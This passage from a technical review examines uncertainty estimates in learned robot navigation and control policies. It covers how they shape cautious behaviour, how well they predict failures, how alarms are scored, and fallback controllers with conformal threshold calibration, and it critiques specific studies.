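The final temperature is −0.01, so this penalty is small. If the published limits of −2 and 2 refer to the logarithm of the standard deviation, moving from the least to the most uncertain surroundings reduces the reward by about 0.08 per step for the two commands together, which is the reward for 3 cm of progress. The extra room that noisy commands require may therefore explain more of the caution than the penalty does.

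Fan and colleagues tested the same architecture with no uncertainty input, with the predicted uncertainty, and with that uncertainty doubled. When an obstacle drove straight at the robot, the version without the input acted as if the obstacle would give way, braked and was hit. The doubled version kept the greatest distance. In a narrow corridor with nothing moving, however, the version with the predicted uncertainty paused and then passed through, while the doubled version hesitated repeatedly at the entrance and never went in, so overestimating the uncertainty by a factor of two was enough to leave the robot stuck.

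Fan and colleagues also simulated a damaged scanner, with 20 robots in a 12-by-12 area and 50 runs per setting. They narrowed the scanner's normal 180-degree view to 150, 120, 90 and 60 degrees by setting the missing beams to a small constant such as 0.1. The uncertainty-aware policy had a higher success rate and a lower collision rate than the baseline at every width, and its lead in success rate grew as the view narrowed. At 60 degrees it also got stuck more often than the baseline. They attribute this to caution, which is plausible, but the constant readings also look like obstacles right beside the robot. They did not report whether the uncertainty estimate rose for the missing beams, and it might even have fallen, because a constant reading is easy to predict.

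### Uncertainty as an input

An engineer who uses a penalty or a fixed variance formula decides in advance how much weight to give uncertainty. In *Learning a Risk-Averse Locomotion Policy from Uncertainty Estimates*, Brunner, Miki and colleagues (2024) let the task reward determine this weight instead. Their four-legged robot, ANYmal, walks using a height map of the ground around it. Its cameras can leave this map incomplete or inaccurate.

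Training has three stages. First, a teacher policy learns in simulation with perfect terrain data. A student policy then learns to imitate the teacher from noisy height maps, while also learning to reconstruct the true terrain and estimate a variance for each height. An ensemble with dropout estimates the epistemic uncertainty. After this stage, the student walks confidently even when the map is useless, because the teacher it imitates always had accurate terrain data. In the last stage, the student receives its own uncertainty as an input and continues to train by reinforcement learning, on terrain that includes obstacles it cannot cross. There is no reward for low uncertainty, but if walking onto poorly seen ground often leads to failure, training makes the robot more careful there.

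In simulation, Brunner and colleagues placed a region of noisy height readings between the robot and its goal and counted how often the robot refused to enter in 20 runs at each noise level. Refusals appeared only after the reinforcement learning stage, and the policy with the uncertainty input refused at lower noise than an otherwise identical policy without it. The robot also slowed down, took smaller steps or backed away.

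The ground in this test was flat, however, so every refusal was unnecessary. The score measures caution, and a robot that never moved would get full marks. A better test would hide a pit in half the runs and count both falls and unnecessary stops.

The trials on the real robot were more convincing, although Brunner and colleagues do not report the number of attempts. When the robot stood on a box and its cameras could not see past the edges, it did not follow a command to walk off. With tape over the front camera, it did not walk forward until the side cameras had seen the ground ahead.

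### A limit instead of a price

A fixed penalty weight such as 200 has no obvious meaning, and engineers usually find it by trial and error. They can instead set a limit d on the average epistemic uncertainty u and let training find the weight. The goal is then to maximise the expected return subject to E[u] ≤ d. A standard way to enforce this uses a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as an adjustable penalty:

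$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[u] - d\right), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{u} - d)\right)$$

Here ū is the average uncertainty measured in the latest runs and η is a step size. With d = 0.02, η = 10 and a measured average of 0.05, the multiplier rises by 0.3 at each update. Once the average uncertainty is below the limit d, the multiplier falls and the robot can pursue its goal more freely.

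The limit is easier to state than a penalty weight, but it depends just as much on the estimator. A limit chosen for a dropout rate of 0.1 would be far too strict at 0.5, because the variance in the earlier linear example was nine times as large at that rate. If no useful behaviour satisfies the limit, the multiplier keeps growing until standing still is the best policy.

A constraint on average uncertainty can also miss a brief spike at a critical moment. A robot with an uncertainty of 0.01 on 99 steps and 1 on the remaining step has an average of 0.0199, just within the limit. It satisfies the constraint even if that one step is when it meets a pedestrian. Limiting uncertainty on the worst few percent of steps would address this, but training would need many more runs to estimate that uncertainty reliably.

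### Avoiding uncertainty and seeking it

UACER adds disagreement as a bonus and the collision planners add it as a cost, but these choices do not necessarily conflict. Epistemic uncertainty is highest where the policy would learn most from new data, so seeking it makes sense while the robot is learning and crashes do little harm. After training, the weights no longer change, so visiting an uncertain place adds risk without improving the policy.

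Lütjens and colleagues use both negative and positive variance weights in one system. During training, they raise the weight linearly from −50,000 to 200. At the start, the largest possible variance earns a bonus of about 12,500, compared with a cost of 25 for certain collision, so the robot goes almost entirely where its networks disagree. It seeks uncertainty until the weight crosses zero, 99.6% of the way through the increase.

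The seeking phase helped when an obstacle was close to the starting point. In that setting, a robot trained with a constant weight kept driving at the obstacle, and 80% of its runs ended in collision. With the rising weight, the robot found a better policy after an average of five training sessions. When the obstacle was further away, both methods reached almost no collisions.

Kahn and colleagues make their robot avoid uncertainty from the first flight because they also train on a real aircraft, where a collision at full speed could end the experiment. The robot still gets the data it needs because it approaches uncertain places slowly instead of staying away. This design is better when real collisions are unavoidable during training, but in a simulator the bonus probably speeds up exploration.

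Seeking aleatoric uncertainty makes no sense in either setting. An unpredictable pedestrian remains unpredictable after a thousand encounters, so a robot rewarded for prediction error could follow the pedestrian indefinitely. Fan and colleagues estimate this kind of uncertainty, and they are right to penalise it.

### Freezing, detours and misleadingly low estimates

Robots that avoid uncertainty can freeze. In Kahn and colleagues' cost function, hovering removes the collision penalty because the speed is zero. If nothing in the scene moves, the next image looks the same, the networks' predictions differ as much as before, and hovering can remain the lowest-cost action. During training, a few slow collisions would bring the predictions into agreement, but after training the networks no longer learn. The robot therefore needs a way to collect better information, and Brunner and colleagues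 propose teaching theirs to turn and look at the unknown ground before it decides whether to proceed.

Detours are a milder form of the same problem. In a test by Fan and colleagues, one set of obstacles in a corridor had a higher uncertainty than the others, and the robot took a longer path to keep away from them. The detour is worthwhile if the uncertainty is a fair guide to risk, but if it reflects only an unusual wall surface, the robot will repeatedly take a longer path for no benefit.

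A more serious failure occurs when the robot lowers the uncertainty estimate without reducing the danger. The scanner on Fan's robot covers only the half-circle in front of it, so facing away from an unpredictable pedestrian would remove the pedestrian from the estimate. The 20-point collision penalty discourages this when the pedestrian is close, but the entropy penalty alone would favour it. Flögel's variance loss, described earlier, can likewise lower the reported variance without making any encounter safer.

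Even an unbiased estimate of variance will be too low on average if a planner selects for low values. Suppose the eleven headings of Lütjens and colleagues all have the same true variance. With 100 independent samples, each estimate has a typical error of about 14%, and the lowest of the eleven, which the planner picks, will on average be about 23% too low. Samples from the same network are not independent, so the real bias may be larger, and it grows with the number of candidate headings.

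Trust-Nav's reward does not penalise action variance. Adding such a penalty would be a natural next step, but it might be dangerous. In the first-layer formula from the previous section, range readings near a wall gave a variance about 80 times lower than readings in open space. If the output variance follows the same pattern, the penalty would reward the robot for driving close to walls, and the training curves would show uncertainty falling as intended. To notice the problem, engineers would have to record the robot's distance from obstacles alongside the uncertainty estimate and check that the two improve together.

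## Does the signal predict failure?

An uncertainty signal can make a robot safer only if high values tend to come before failures. Researchers support this with evidence for three different claims. The weakest is that uncertainty rises as the sensor readings get noisier. A stronger claim is that it rises in conditions where the policy performs worse on average. The strongest, which a step-by-step alarm requires, is that within a single run, under the same conditions, uncertainty is higher at the steps where the command is about to fail. If only the first two hold, the signal can indicate that failures are more common in the current conditions, but not at which step one will happen.

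### Trust-Nav's variance curves

Bockrath and colleagues added Gaussian noise or an FGSM attack to Trust-Nav's input at several strengths. At each strength they averaged the action variance over all test frames, subtracted the average for clean input, and plotted the result against the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\lVert n\rVert^2}$$

Here s is the clean input and n is the perturbation. At 20 dB, the signal has 100 times the noise's power and about 10 times its amplitude. Below 20 dB, the variance rose sharply. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired values tend to shift in one direction, gave p < 0.01 for the difference between high and low signal-to-noise ratios.

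This is good evidence that large perturbations raise the average variance. However, a laser error of 1% of the range, the figure in *DCLP++*, corresponds to 40 dB, far from where the variance rises sharply. The first-layer formula derived earlier also predicts a similar shape from the length of the input alone. The p-value shows only that the shift is consistent, because eight pairs that all rise, by however little, give p = 0.008 in a two-sided test.

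The link between variance and performance is weaker. Trust-Nav's average reward fell by about 8% under attack but only 0.5% under Gaussian noise, even though the noise raised the variance. An alarm triggered by that increase would mostly have interrupted good driving.

Neither comparison shows which steps fail, because averaging over frames removes that information. Suppose a policy under heavy noise makes 90 sound steps and 10 failing ones. Three very different signals could produce the same average:

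| | Clean input | Noisy, sound steps | Noisy, failing steps | Noisy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal A | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Signal B | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Signal C | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.020 |

All three signals double under noise and would pass the test that Bockrath and colleagues applied, but only signal B could trigger a useful alarm. Signal A indicates only the noise, and signal C is lowest at the steps that fail. A network whose variance shrinks near walls could plausibly produce signal C.

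Bockrath and colleagues observed that, within runs under strong attacks, the robot slowed down and hesitated before turns when the variance spiked. They interpret the spikes as the model recognising unreliable decisions. But because the robot draws its actions from a Gaussian with that same variance, a larger variance could cause the hesitation directly, whether or not the decisions were unreliable. They don't report how often a spike was followed by a collision, or how often it was not.

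### Uncertainty just before a collision

Flögel and colleagues looked at individual encounters, comparing the feature uncertainty one step before a collision with that at the point of closest approach in runs without one. They averaged the uncertainty over the last four steps. With dropout, it was higher before collisions for two of the disturbances, which they call action noise and velocity noise (the latter probably means the faster humans). With the ensemble, there was no difference.

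This is the best evidence from navigation that an uncertainty signal separates failing moments from safe ones. It compares the step before a collision with the closest approach in a safe run, which is much better than using a safe moment with no one nearby. But the robot is almost touching the person one step before a collision, whereas the closest approach in a safe run may leave half a metre between them. Feature uncertainty generally rose in close situations, so the difference may partly reflect distance. Comparing moments at the same distance and level of disturbance would be cleaner. A warning one step before a collision also leaves almost no time to react.

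The choice of signal also matters. Action uncertainty stayed low as the robot approached a person, so an alarm based on it would not go off, whether or not the command was safe.

Flögel and colleagues also trained a network to predict collisions from the uncertainties and their recent history. It performed well only for action noise, and they could not claim that it would generalise. This counts against a general link between uncertainty and collisions, since a trained network should be able to find a pattern that a simple threshold would miss. However, the poor results may also be due to the network or its training data.

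### How to score an alarm

To score an alarm step by step, we have to decide which steps were unreliable. A robot that hits a door frame at step 100 may have made its mistake at step 80, so one option is to count every step in a fixed window before the collision as unreliable.

The detection rate is the share of unreliable steps at which the alarm goes off, and the false-alarm rate is the share of reliable steps at which it goes off. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unreliable step scores higher than a randomly chosen reliable one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two unreliable steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three reliable ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the unreliable step scores higher in five of the six pairs, so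 the AUROC is 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the arbitrary scale of dropout variance doesn't affect it. Calibration depends on the values themselves. Failure probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the steps given a 20% probability fail. Variance is not a probability, so engineers have to use recorded failures to convert it into one. Even a well-calibrated monitor may not be a useful alarm. If one step in 100 fails, a monitor that reports 1% at every step is perfectly calibrated but never gives a warning.

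Warning time is the interval between the alarm and the failure. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs one second to stop, so at ten steps per second, the alarm must come at least ten steps before impact.

When failures are rare, even an alarm with good rates is usually wrong. Suppose 1 step in 100 is unreliable, and the alarm catches 90% of these with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 steps it goes off at 90 of the 100 unreliable steps and at 495 of the 9,900 reliable ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15%, are right. With a share p of unreliable steps, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

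$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

At ten steps per second, the robot would give a false alarm every two seconds on average. Successive scans are similar, so many of these false alarms would come in clusters, causing fewer but longer interruptions. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

We should also distinguish rates per step from rates per run. If false alarms were independent across steps, a 5% false-alarm rate per step would produce at least one false alarm in 99% of 100-step runs.

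### Detecting faults in simulated control tasks

Neither navigation study reports detection rates or an AUROC. The studies that directly measure detection used other tasks. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander. The lander's policy reads eight numbers, such as position, speed and tilt, and fires one of three engines or none. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 flights for each of nine faults. Every fault began at step 166 of a flight that could last up to 500 steps.

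One detector uses ensemble disagreement, but the networks in its ensemble predict the lander's next state from the current state and action. It therefore measures uncertainty about the lander's motion, not about the command. The table compares it with the two detectors that had the highest average AUROC:

| Detector | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% detection | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
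| Error in the predicted next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Patterns in recent readings | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |

Detection delay is the number of steps from the start of a fault to the first alarm, or 334 if there is no alarm. The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest of the eight. Mittag and colleagues had set its threshold to the highest score on a separate set of normal data, so faulty steps often scored higher than normal ones without reaching the threshold. For one fault, it never raised an alarm. A high AUROC therefore shows that a good threshold may exist, but the chosen threshold can still be a poor one.

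The main problem with ensemble disagreement is its false-alarm rate. If a fault affected one step in 100, then with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 64%, only about 1.5% of alarms would coincide with a fault.

Mittag and colleagues also found that several scores rise late in a flight even without a fault. When they labelled the later part of normal flights as faulty, ensemble disagreement reached an AUROC of about 0.67, although these flights had no faults. They therefore compared each faulty flight with a normal one from the same random seed, at the same time steps. This control reduced the AUROC of one detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, from 0.90 to 0.54. Flögel's comparison needs a similar control that matches cases by distance to the person instead of by time.

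The benchmark tests fault detection rather than failure prediction, because its labels mark when a fault begins, whether or not the lander crashes. For five of the nine faults, Mittag and colleagues edited recordings of finished flights, so the faults could not have affected those flights. Three of these five were the easiest to detect. For Gaussian sensor noise, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.999.

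Good results on one kind of fault may not carry over to another. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested detectors on noise that is correlated over time. The detector based on next-state error had the best AUROC on the lunar lander, but here it averaged between 0.51 and 0.59 across three groups of tests, little better than chance. A detector designed to find patterns over time did better in nearly every setting.

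### Uncertainty before crashes in a driving simulator

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared a driving network's uncertainty with its failures. They studied DAVE-2, a network that learns to steer from camera images by imitating human drivers, in the Udacity driving simulator. They took more than 250 failures, such as driving off the road, from over 70 existing simulations. Some happened in unfamiliar conditions, such as snow at night, and others involved networks that researchers had deliberately damaged to imitate development bugs.

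Grewal and colleagues set the alarm threshold using normal driving alone, then checked whether the uncertainty crossed it in a window before each failure. Dropout and ensembles both gave warnings several seconds ahead for most failures. They detected 6–15% more failures than two earlier monitors, one based on how well a network can reconstruct the camera image and the other on maps of where the driving network directs its attention. The best method reached an F₃ score of 94%. This score combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of alarms that are right:

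$$F_3 = \frac{10PR}{9P+R}$$

F₃ gives much more weight to catching failures than to avoiding false alarms, so a monitor that caught every failure could score 94% with a precision of only 61%. But Grewal and colleagues report that ensembles caught most failures without any false alarms, even with fairly few networks, so the ensembles' precision was probably much higher than 61%.

Grewal's strong result for ensembles contrasts with the result in Flögel's navigation study. Grewal's networks all learned from the same human driving, and this shared training data may explain the strong result, as with Zhu's critics.

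This is much stronger evidence than a rising average, because it links uncertainty to particular failures and leaves time to react. But a monitor that only detected snow would also give a warning before a crash in snow. To show that the uncertainty predicts the crash, we need to know how often the alarm goes off on snowy stretches where the car stays on the road. Lane keeping is also an easier task than indoor navigation, where a robot must choose a route to its goal as well as avoid obstacles.

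### FIPER and harmless novelty

Novelty is harmless when the policy can handle it. For example, a new carpet may not change which command is right. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a method designed to distinguish such cases from real failures. The policies it monitors imitate demonstrations, using diffusion or flow matching to turn random numbers into a short sequence of actions. Sampling such a policy repeatedly on one observation gives a batch of possible plans.

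FIPER computes one score from the observation and one from the batch. The observation score is the distance between the outputs of two networks. One has fixed random weights and processes features of the observation, and the other learns to reproduce its output on data from successful runs. The outputs nearly match on familiar observations and usually differ more on unfamiliar ones.

For each future step, FIPER sorts the sampled positions into bins of fixed size and calculates the entropy of their distribution across the bins. The action score is the sum of these entropies. Entropy handles a choice between safe routes better than variance does. Suppose half the sampled headings are −0.4 rad and half are 0.4 rad, two clear ways around a pillar. The variance is 0.16 rad² and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples instead spread evenly over eight headings across the same range, the variance falls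 to about 0.07 rad², but the entropy rises to 3 bits. An alarm based on variance would therefore rank the two clear routes as the more uncertain case.

FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both exceed their thresholds. To set the thresholds, Römer and colleagues used 50 successful runs for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two real ones, with no examples of failure. The robots sorted or stacked blocks, pushed a T-shaped object, folded a rope into a pretzel and pushed a chair under a table. The results are averages over the five tasks, and the alarm time is a fraction of the maximum run length:

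| Alarm when | Threshold | Failed runs detected | Successful runs without an alarm | Alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Sensitive, varies over time | 91% | 65% | 0.30 |
| Both scores are high | Strict, varies over time | 72% | 84% | 0.47 |
| Either score is high | Strict, constant | 93% | 43% | 0.20 |
| Either score is high | Sensitive, varies over time | 100% | 5% | 0.02 |

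Römer and colleagues prefer the setting in the top row, which detects nearly all failures but interrupts 35% of successful runs. Failures were common in these tests, at 11% to 71% of runs depending on the task and conditions. For a policy that failed in one run in ten, only about 22% of the alarms would be right. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that worked best on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The comparison with rival methods is still fair because they tuned those the same way.

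The strict thresholds come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the false-alarm rate for new runs drawn from the same conditions as the calibration runs. The preferred threshold has no such guarantee. With ten calibration runs, a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so a constant threshold chosen from their highest scores can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 9%. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over target rates from 10% down to 1%, a range mostly below that limit. The conformal guarantee also doesn't cover successful runs in unfamiliar conditions, where harmless novelty causes false alarms.

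The alarm time of 0.30 means that the alarm came, on average, 30% of the way through the maximum run length. It does not show how long the robot had before its mistake became irreversible. Run length can also inflate accuracy. When Römer and colleagues added up scores from the beginning of a run instead of over a recent window, accuracy could improve, but mainly because failed runs last longer and so collect higher totals, and an alarm raised for that reason comes too late to help.

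To check whether its scores respond to failure rather than harmless novelty, the FIPER paper grouped runs by whether the conditions were familiar and whether the robot succeeded. On average, both scores were higher for failures in familiar conditions than for successes in unfamiliar ones, as a useful score should be. A competing method that measured only the distance from known observations raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

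None of the five tasks was navigation. The closest was the chair-pushing task, in which a mobile robot with an arm moves around the room. FIPER reached 96% accuracy there (the average of the percentages of failed and successful runs it classified correctly), but in only 20 test runs. Römer and colleagues expect the method to work for navigation if the run has a clear goal and a time limit, with the entropy calculated from the predicted positions of the robot's base. Nothing in the method rules this out, but the policy would have to produce batches of plans, which an ordinary reinforcement learning policy does not do.

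### Confident errors

Besides raising false alarms on harmless novelty, the signal can miss confident errors, which are wrong commands given with low uncertainty. One cause is a fault that leaves the readings looking normal. In the tests by Mittag and colleagues, delayed observations were among the hardest faults to detect. The detector with the best AUROC reached only 0.70 and took an average of 323 of the 334 remaining steps to raise an alarm. If a robot moves at 0.5 m/s and receives ten scans per second, a delay of ten scans makes every obstacle ahead appear half a metre further away than it is. Yet each scan is accurate for where the robot was one second earlier and may closely resemble thousands in the training data.

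The policy may also act before there is any evidence of trouble. Römer and colleagues sometimes twisted the rope along its length before the robot began to fold it. The twist became visible only after the robot had put one end down and the rope sprang back, so no score based on the current observation could have given a warning before then. A navigation robot could face the same problem with a patch of wet floor that looks dry.

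An unfamiliar scene can also produce agreement on the wrong command. Flögel and colleagues report that their policy performed worse outside its training scenario and that its actions there were overconfident. Lowering the alarm threshold is a poor remedy, because a confident error can have the same uncertainty score as thousands of sound steps. A threshold low enough to catch the error would also trigger the alarm at all of those steps.

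## Acting on the signal: thresholds, recovery and requests for help

An alarm prevents a collision only if the behaviour that takes over is safer than the policy at that moment. For a robot with uncertainty u, switching to a fallback makes sense when

$$P(\text{failure} \mid u, \text{policy}) > P(\text{failure} \mid u, \text{fallback})$$

Even a perfect signal is useless if the fallback fails in the same places as the learned policy, and a very good fallback can make a crude signal look excellent. Experiments usually compare a robot that has a signal, a threshold and a fallback with one that has none of them, so their results show only the combined effect of all three.

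### Handing control to ORCA

Flögel and colleagues let their robot follow its learned social behaviour until an encounter looks risky. Control then passes to Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), a classical method that rules out velocities leading to a collision and assumes that each party does half of the avoiding. The printed rule hands over when all three of these conditions hold:

$$\left(u^{\text{ep}} > \lambda_{\text{ep}} \;\text{ or }\; u^{\text{feat}} > \lambda_{\text{f}}\right), \qquad d_t + 0.5\,|\Delta v_t| < 0.9, \qquad d_{t-1} \leq d_t$$

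Here u^ep is the epistemic uncertainty of the heading and u^feat is the feature uncertainty, both smoothed over recent steps. The distance to the nearest person is d, and Δv is that person's velocity relative to the robot. The thresholds for heading and feature uncertainty are 0.03 and 0.3 with dropout, and 0.08 and 0.0033 with the ensemble. While ORCA is in control, it multiplies each person's observed radius by 1.5, so the robot keeps further away.

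The inequality in the approach condition appears to be reversed. According to the text, the switch should turn off once the robot is moving away from the person, but the printed condition is true when the distance has grown or stayed the same. An implementation should require the distance to be shrinking.

The proximity condition has a similar problem. Adding the relative speed to the distance makes the switch harder to activate for fast encounters. At a relative speed of 1 m/s, the person would have to be within 0.4 m, and above 1.8 m/s the switch could never activate. Subtracting the speed term would give an earlier warning for faster people, which is presumably the intention. The code probably differs from the printed rule in both places, since the switch prevented many collisions even with fast-moving humans:

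| Disturbance | Collisions prevented, dropout | Collisions prevented, ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | 100% | 79% |
| Action noise | 6% | 0% |
| Faster humans | 56% | 16% |
| More humans | 81% | 59% |

The switch was almost useless against action noise, probably because the noise disturbs ORCA's commands as well as the policy's. For example, a robot that slips when turning will slip under either controller.

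The perfect score for observation noise is surprising if ORCA received the same noisy positions as the policy, but the paper does not specify which positions ORCA received. If it used the simulator's true positions, it had an advantage that a real robot would lack. The simulated humans also follow an ORCA-based model, so they do half of the work of avoiding a collision. A real pedestrian looking at a phone may not, although the enlarged radius would give the robot some margin.

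### Was the uncertainty necessary?

These results do not show how much the uncertainty signal helped prevent collisions, because Flögel and colleagues report no run in which ORCA took over whenever a person came close, regardless of uncertainty. Such a rule might have prevented just as many collisions.

Dropout's lead over the ensemble does not settle the question. If a faulty uncertainty signal exceeded its threshold at every step, the switch would depend only on distance, and it might match or beat dropout's results. The feature uncertainty also rose in close encounters generally, so it may partly repeat the information in the proximity condition.

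A pure distance rule would make the robot abandon its social behaviour in every close encounter. Using uncertainty might prevent nearly as many collisions with fewer handovers. An experimenter could test this by plotting prevented collisions against the share of time under ORCA, for both the distance rule and the full switch.

Flögel and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand after studying how the uncertainty responded to the disturbances. They acknowledge that this analysis must come first and is harder for a method with low sensitivity, such as their ensemble. The tests then used the same kinds of disturbance, so the thresholds may work less well against an unexpected one than they do in the table.

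Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, ran the kind of comparison that is missing here, though with a robot arm. A safety critic, trained with the evidential regression described earlier, predicts the discounted probability of a future safety violation and the epistemic uncertainty of that prediction. If either exceeds its threshold, a recovery policy replaces the proposed action. Shithil and Liu trained the recovery policy on 150 to 200 human demonstrations per task, all starting close to a failure. They then compared a switch that used only the predicted risk with one that used both quantities:

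| Task | Success, risk only | Success, both | Unsafe events, risk only | Unsafe events, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the middle block of a stack (simulated) | 77% | 81% | 234 | 154 |
| Placing a nut on a peg (simulated) | 63% | 67% | 360 | 310 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real) | 66% | 83% | 32 | 15 |

The unsafe events counted here occurred while the arm was still learning. There were 220, 358 and 35 of them with an ordinary critic, which outputs only a risk estimate, so evidential training brought no clear benefit until the switch used the uncertainty. However, uncertainty was a poor substitute for risk. A switch using only uncertainty allowed about 11% more unsafe events than one using only risk, calculated from the percentages that Shithil and Liu give.

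The two versions must have differed in more than the uncertainty condition. In unfamiliar USB tests, the share of safe runs without an alarm was 64% without that condition and 91% with it, but a second condition joined by "or" can only add alarms if the risk condition stays the same. The risk thresholds or the training of the critics may also have differed. Even so, the version with both conditions had fewer unsafe events in all three tasks, which is better evidence than a comparison with no switch.

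### Correcting a classical controller

A robot can also add its policy's output to a classical controller's by default, and drop it when the policy is uncertain. *Residual Reactive Navigation* (Rana, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) starts from a potential-field controller, which steers as if the goal attracted the robot and obstacles repelled it. This controller tends to oscillate and can get stuck between obstacles, so a learned policy adds a correction to the robot's speed and turning rate.

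At each step, Rana and colleagues run 100 dropout passes and compute the variance of both corrections. The larger variance becomes the probability of ignoring the policy and using the classical command alone:

$$\varepsilon = \max\left(\sigma^2_{\delta v},\, \sigma^2_{\delta\omega}\right)$$

This removes the need for a threshold but makes the robot's behaviour depend directly on the arbitrary scale of the dropout variance. The corrections lie between −1 and 1, so ε cannot exceed 1. With a standard deviation of 0.3, which is large on this scale, ε is only 0.09 and the correction reaches the wheels in 91% of steps. The standard deviation would have to be about 0.71 for the classical controller to act alone half the time.

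In simulated environments that were new to the policy, the classical controller succeeded in 80% of runs, the combination without switching in 87%, and the combination with switching in 93%. Selective fallback to the classical controller therefore helped, although always falling back would have been worse than never doing so. However, all the success rates in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so if there were 15 runs per method, switching produced only one more success.

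Rana and colleagues then drove a real robot along two routes in an office. On the first, the robot took 211 seconds with switching, 274 without it and 256 with the classical controller alone. The second route included a long, narrow corridor unlike anything in training, where the robot collided without switching. With switching, it finished the route in 223 seconds, compared with 422 for the classical controller alone. The policy's uncertainty rose where the robot had failed without switching, and the robot with switching repeatedly fell back on the classical controller. The test demonstrates the idea well, but two routes are too few to estimate how often it works.

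### Setting a threshold with recorded failures

If engineers have records of failures, they can choose a threshold by measuring its performance on runs kept out of training. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026) do this in *DUGM-R* for a TurtleBot3 in clinics and offices. They train a navigation policy, freeze it, and let it drive 50,000 simulated episodes without recovery. They then label each step by whether a collision followed within four seconds and train a separate network to predict the label.

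On a held-out part of these episodes, an acceptable threshold had to catch at least 90% of the steps that preceded a collision, with a false-alarm rate of at most 25% and an average warning of at least half a second. The acceptable threshold with the fewest false alarms was 0.634, which caught 90.0% of those steps and had a false-alarm rate of 1.14%. If one step in 100 preceded a collision, about 44% of the alarms would be right, by the formula given earlier. Half a second is a short warning, but this robot moves at no more than 0.22 m/s, so it travels at most 11 cm in that time.

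The trigger is a collision-risk score rather than the policy's uncertainty. Uncertainty about how obstacles will move can still affect the score through the map that the networks receive. The software tracks each moving obstacle and predicts its position up to four seconds ahead as an ellipse that grows over time. Unexpected acceleration alone adds a standard deviation of 0.25 m along the direction of motion after one second, and the total standard deviation cannot exceed 0.8 m. An unpredictable pedestrian therefore occupies more of the map, which can raise the risk score even when the policy has plenty of experience with such scenes.

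When the score exceeds the threshold, a recovery policy takes over. Its training reward replaces the term for progress towards the goal with one for the reduction in the risk score from one step to the next. Feng and colleagues report that recovery reduced collisions further in simulation and that the trend held on the real robot. They describe the score as uncalibrated, so a score of 0.634 does not mean a 63.4% chance of collision.

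Control returns to the original policy only when the score falls to 0.317, half the activation threshold. The gap between the two thresholds, called hysteresis, prevents rapid switching. With a single threshold of 0.5, a score that wavered between 0.45 and 0.55 could change the controller at every step, and the robot might follow neither plan long enough to escape. Shithil and Liu use single thresholds, and they list repeated switching near failures as a limitation.

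Their thresholds also come from recorded outcomes, with 50 successful and 50 failed runs per task. The uncertainty thresholds range from 0.45 to 0.64 across the three tasks, so an engineer cannot simply copy a value from one task to another. Raising or lowering both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9%, which suggests that the exact values matter less than having some suitable data.

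### Conformal calibration without failures

Demonstrations for imitation learning usually contain only successful runs, which engineers can use to limit the false-alarm rate but not to measure the detection rate. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) uses conformal prediction to limit the false-alarm rate in a robot that navigates by camera. It retrains the policy so that the image encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution, which training pulls towards a standard Gaussian. Unfamiliar images tend to produce distributions further from the standard Gaussian, so *InFeR* uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two as its score.

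To set the threshold, they cut held-out drives into segments of equal length. One group of segments gives the average score μ_t at each step t. For every segment j in a second group, they find how far its score s rises above that average:

$$d_j = \max_t\,(s_{j,t} - \mu_t)$$

The alarm goes off when a new score exceeds μ_t + w, where w is a high quantile of the values d_j. Because each d_j is the largest excess in its segment, the false-alarm rate applies to the whole segment rather than to each step.

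An example with 19 calibration segments and a target false-alarm rate of 10% shows where the guarantee comes from. Let w be the 18th smallest of the 19 excesses. If only chance distinguishes a new segment from the calibration segments, its excess is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds w only in 19th or 20th place, so the probability of a false alarm is 2/20, or 10%. This holds whatever the shape of the score's distribution, even if the score is a poor measure of uncertainty.

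Conformal calibration limits false alarms on familiar runs, whatever score it uses. This generality is also a weakness, because even a random number would satisfy the same guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the alarm will catch.

Exchangeability means that only chance distinguishes the segments. Wang and colleagues argue that their segments are exchangeable because they do not overlap and each score depends only on observations in its own segment. These properties are not sufficient, because two segments from the same drive through a dark corridor may both have high scores. As a result, 100 segments from five drives contain less information about the next drive than 100 segments from separate drives.

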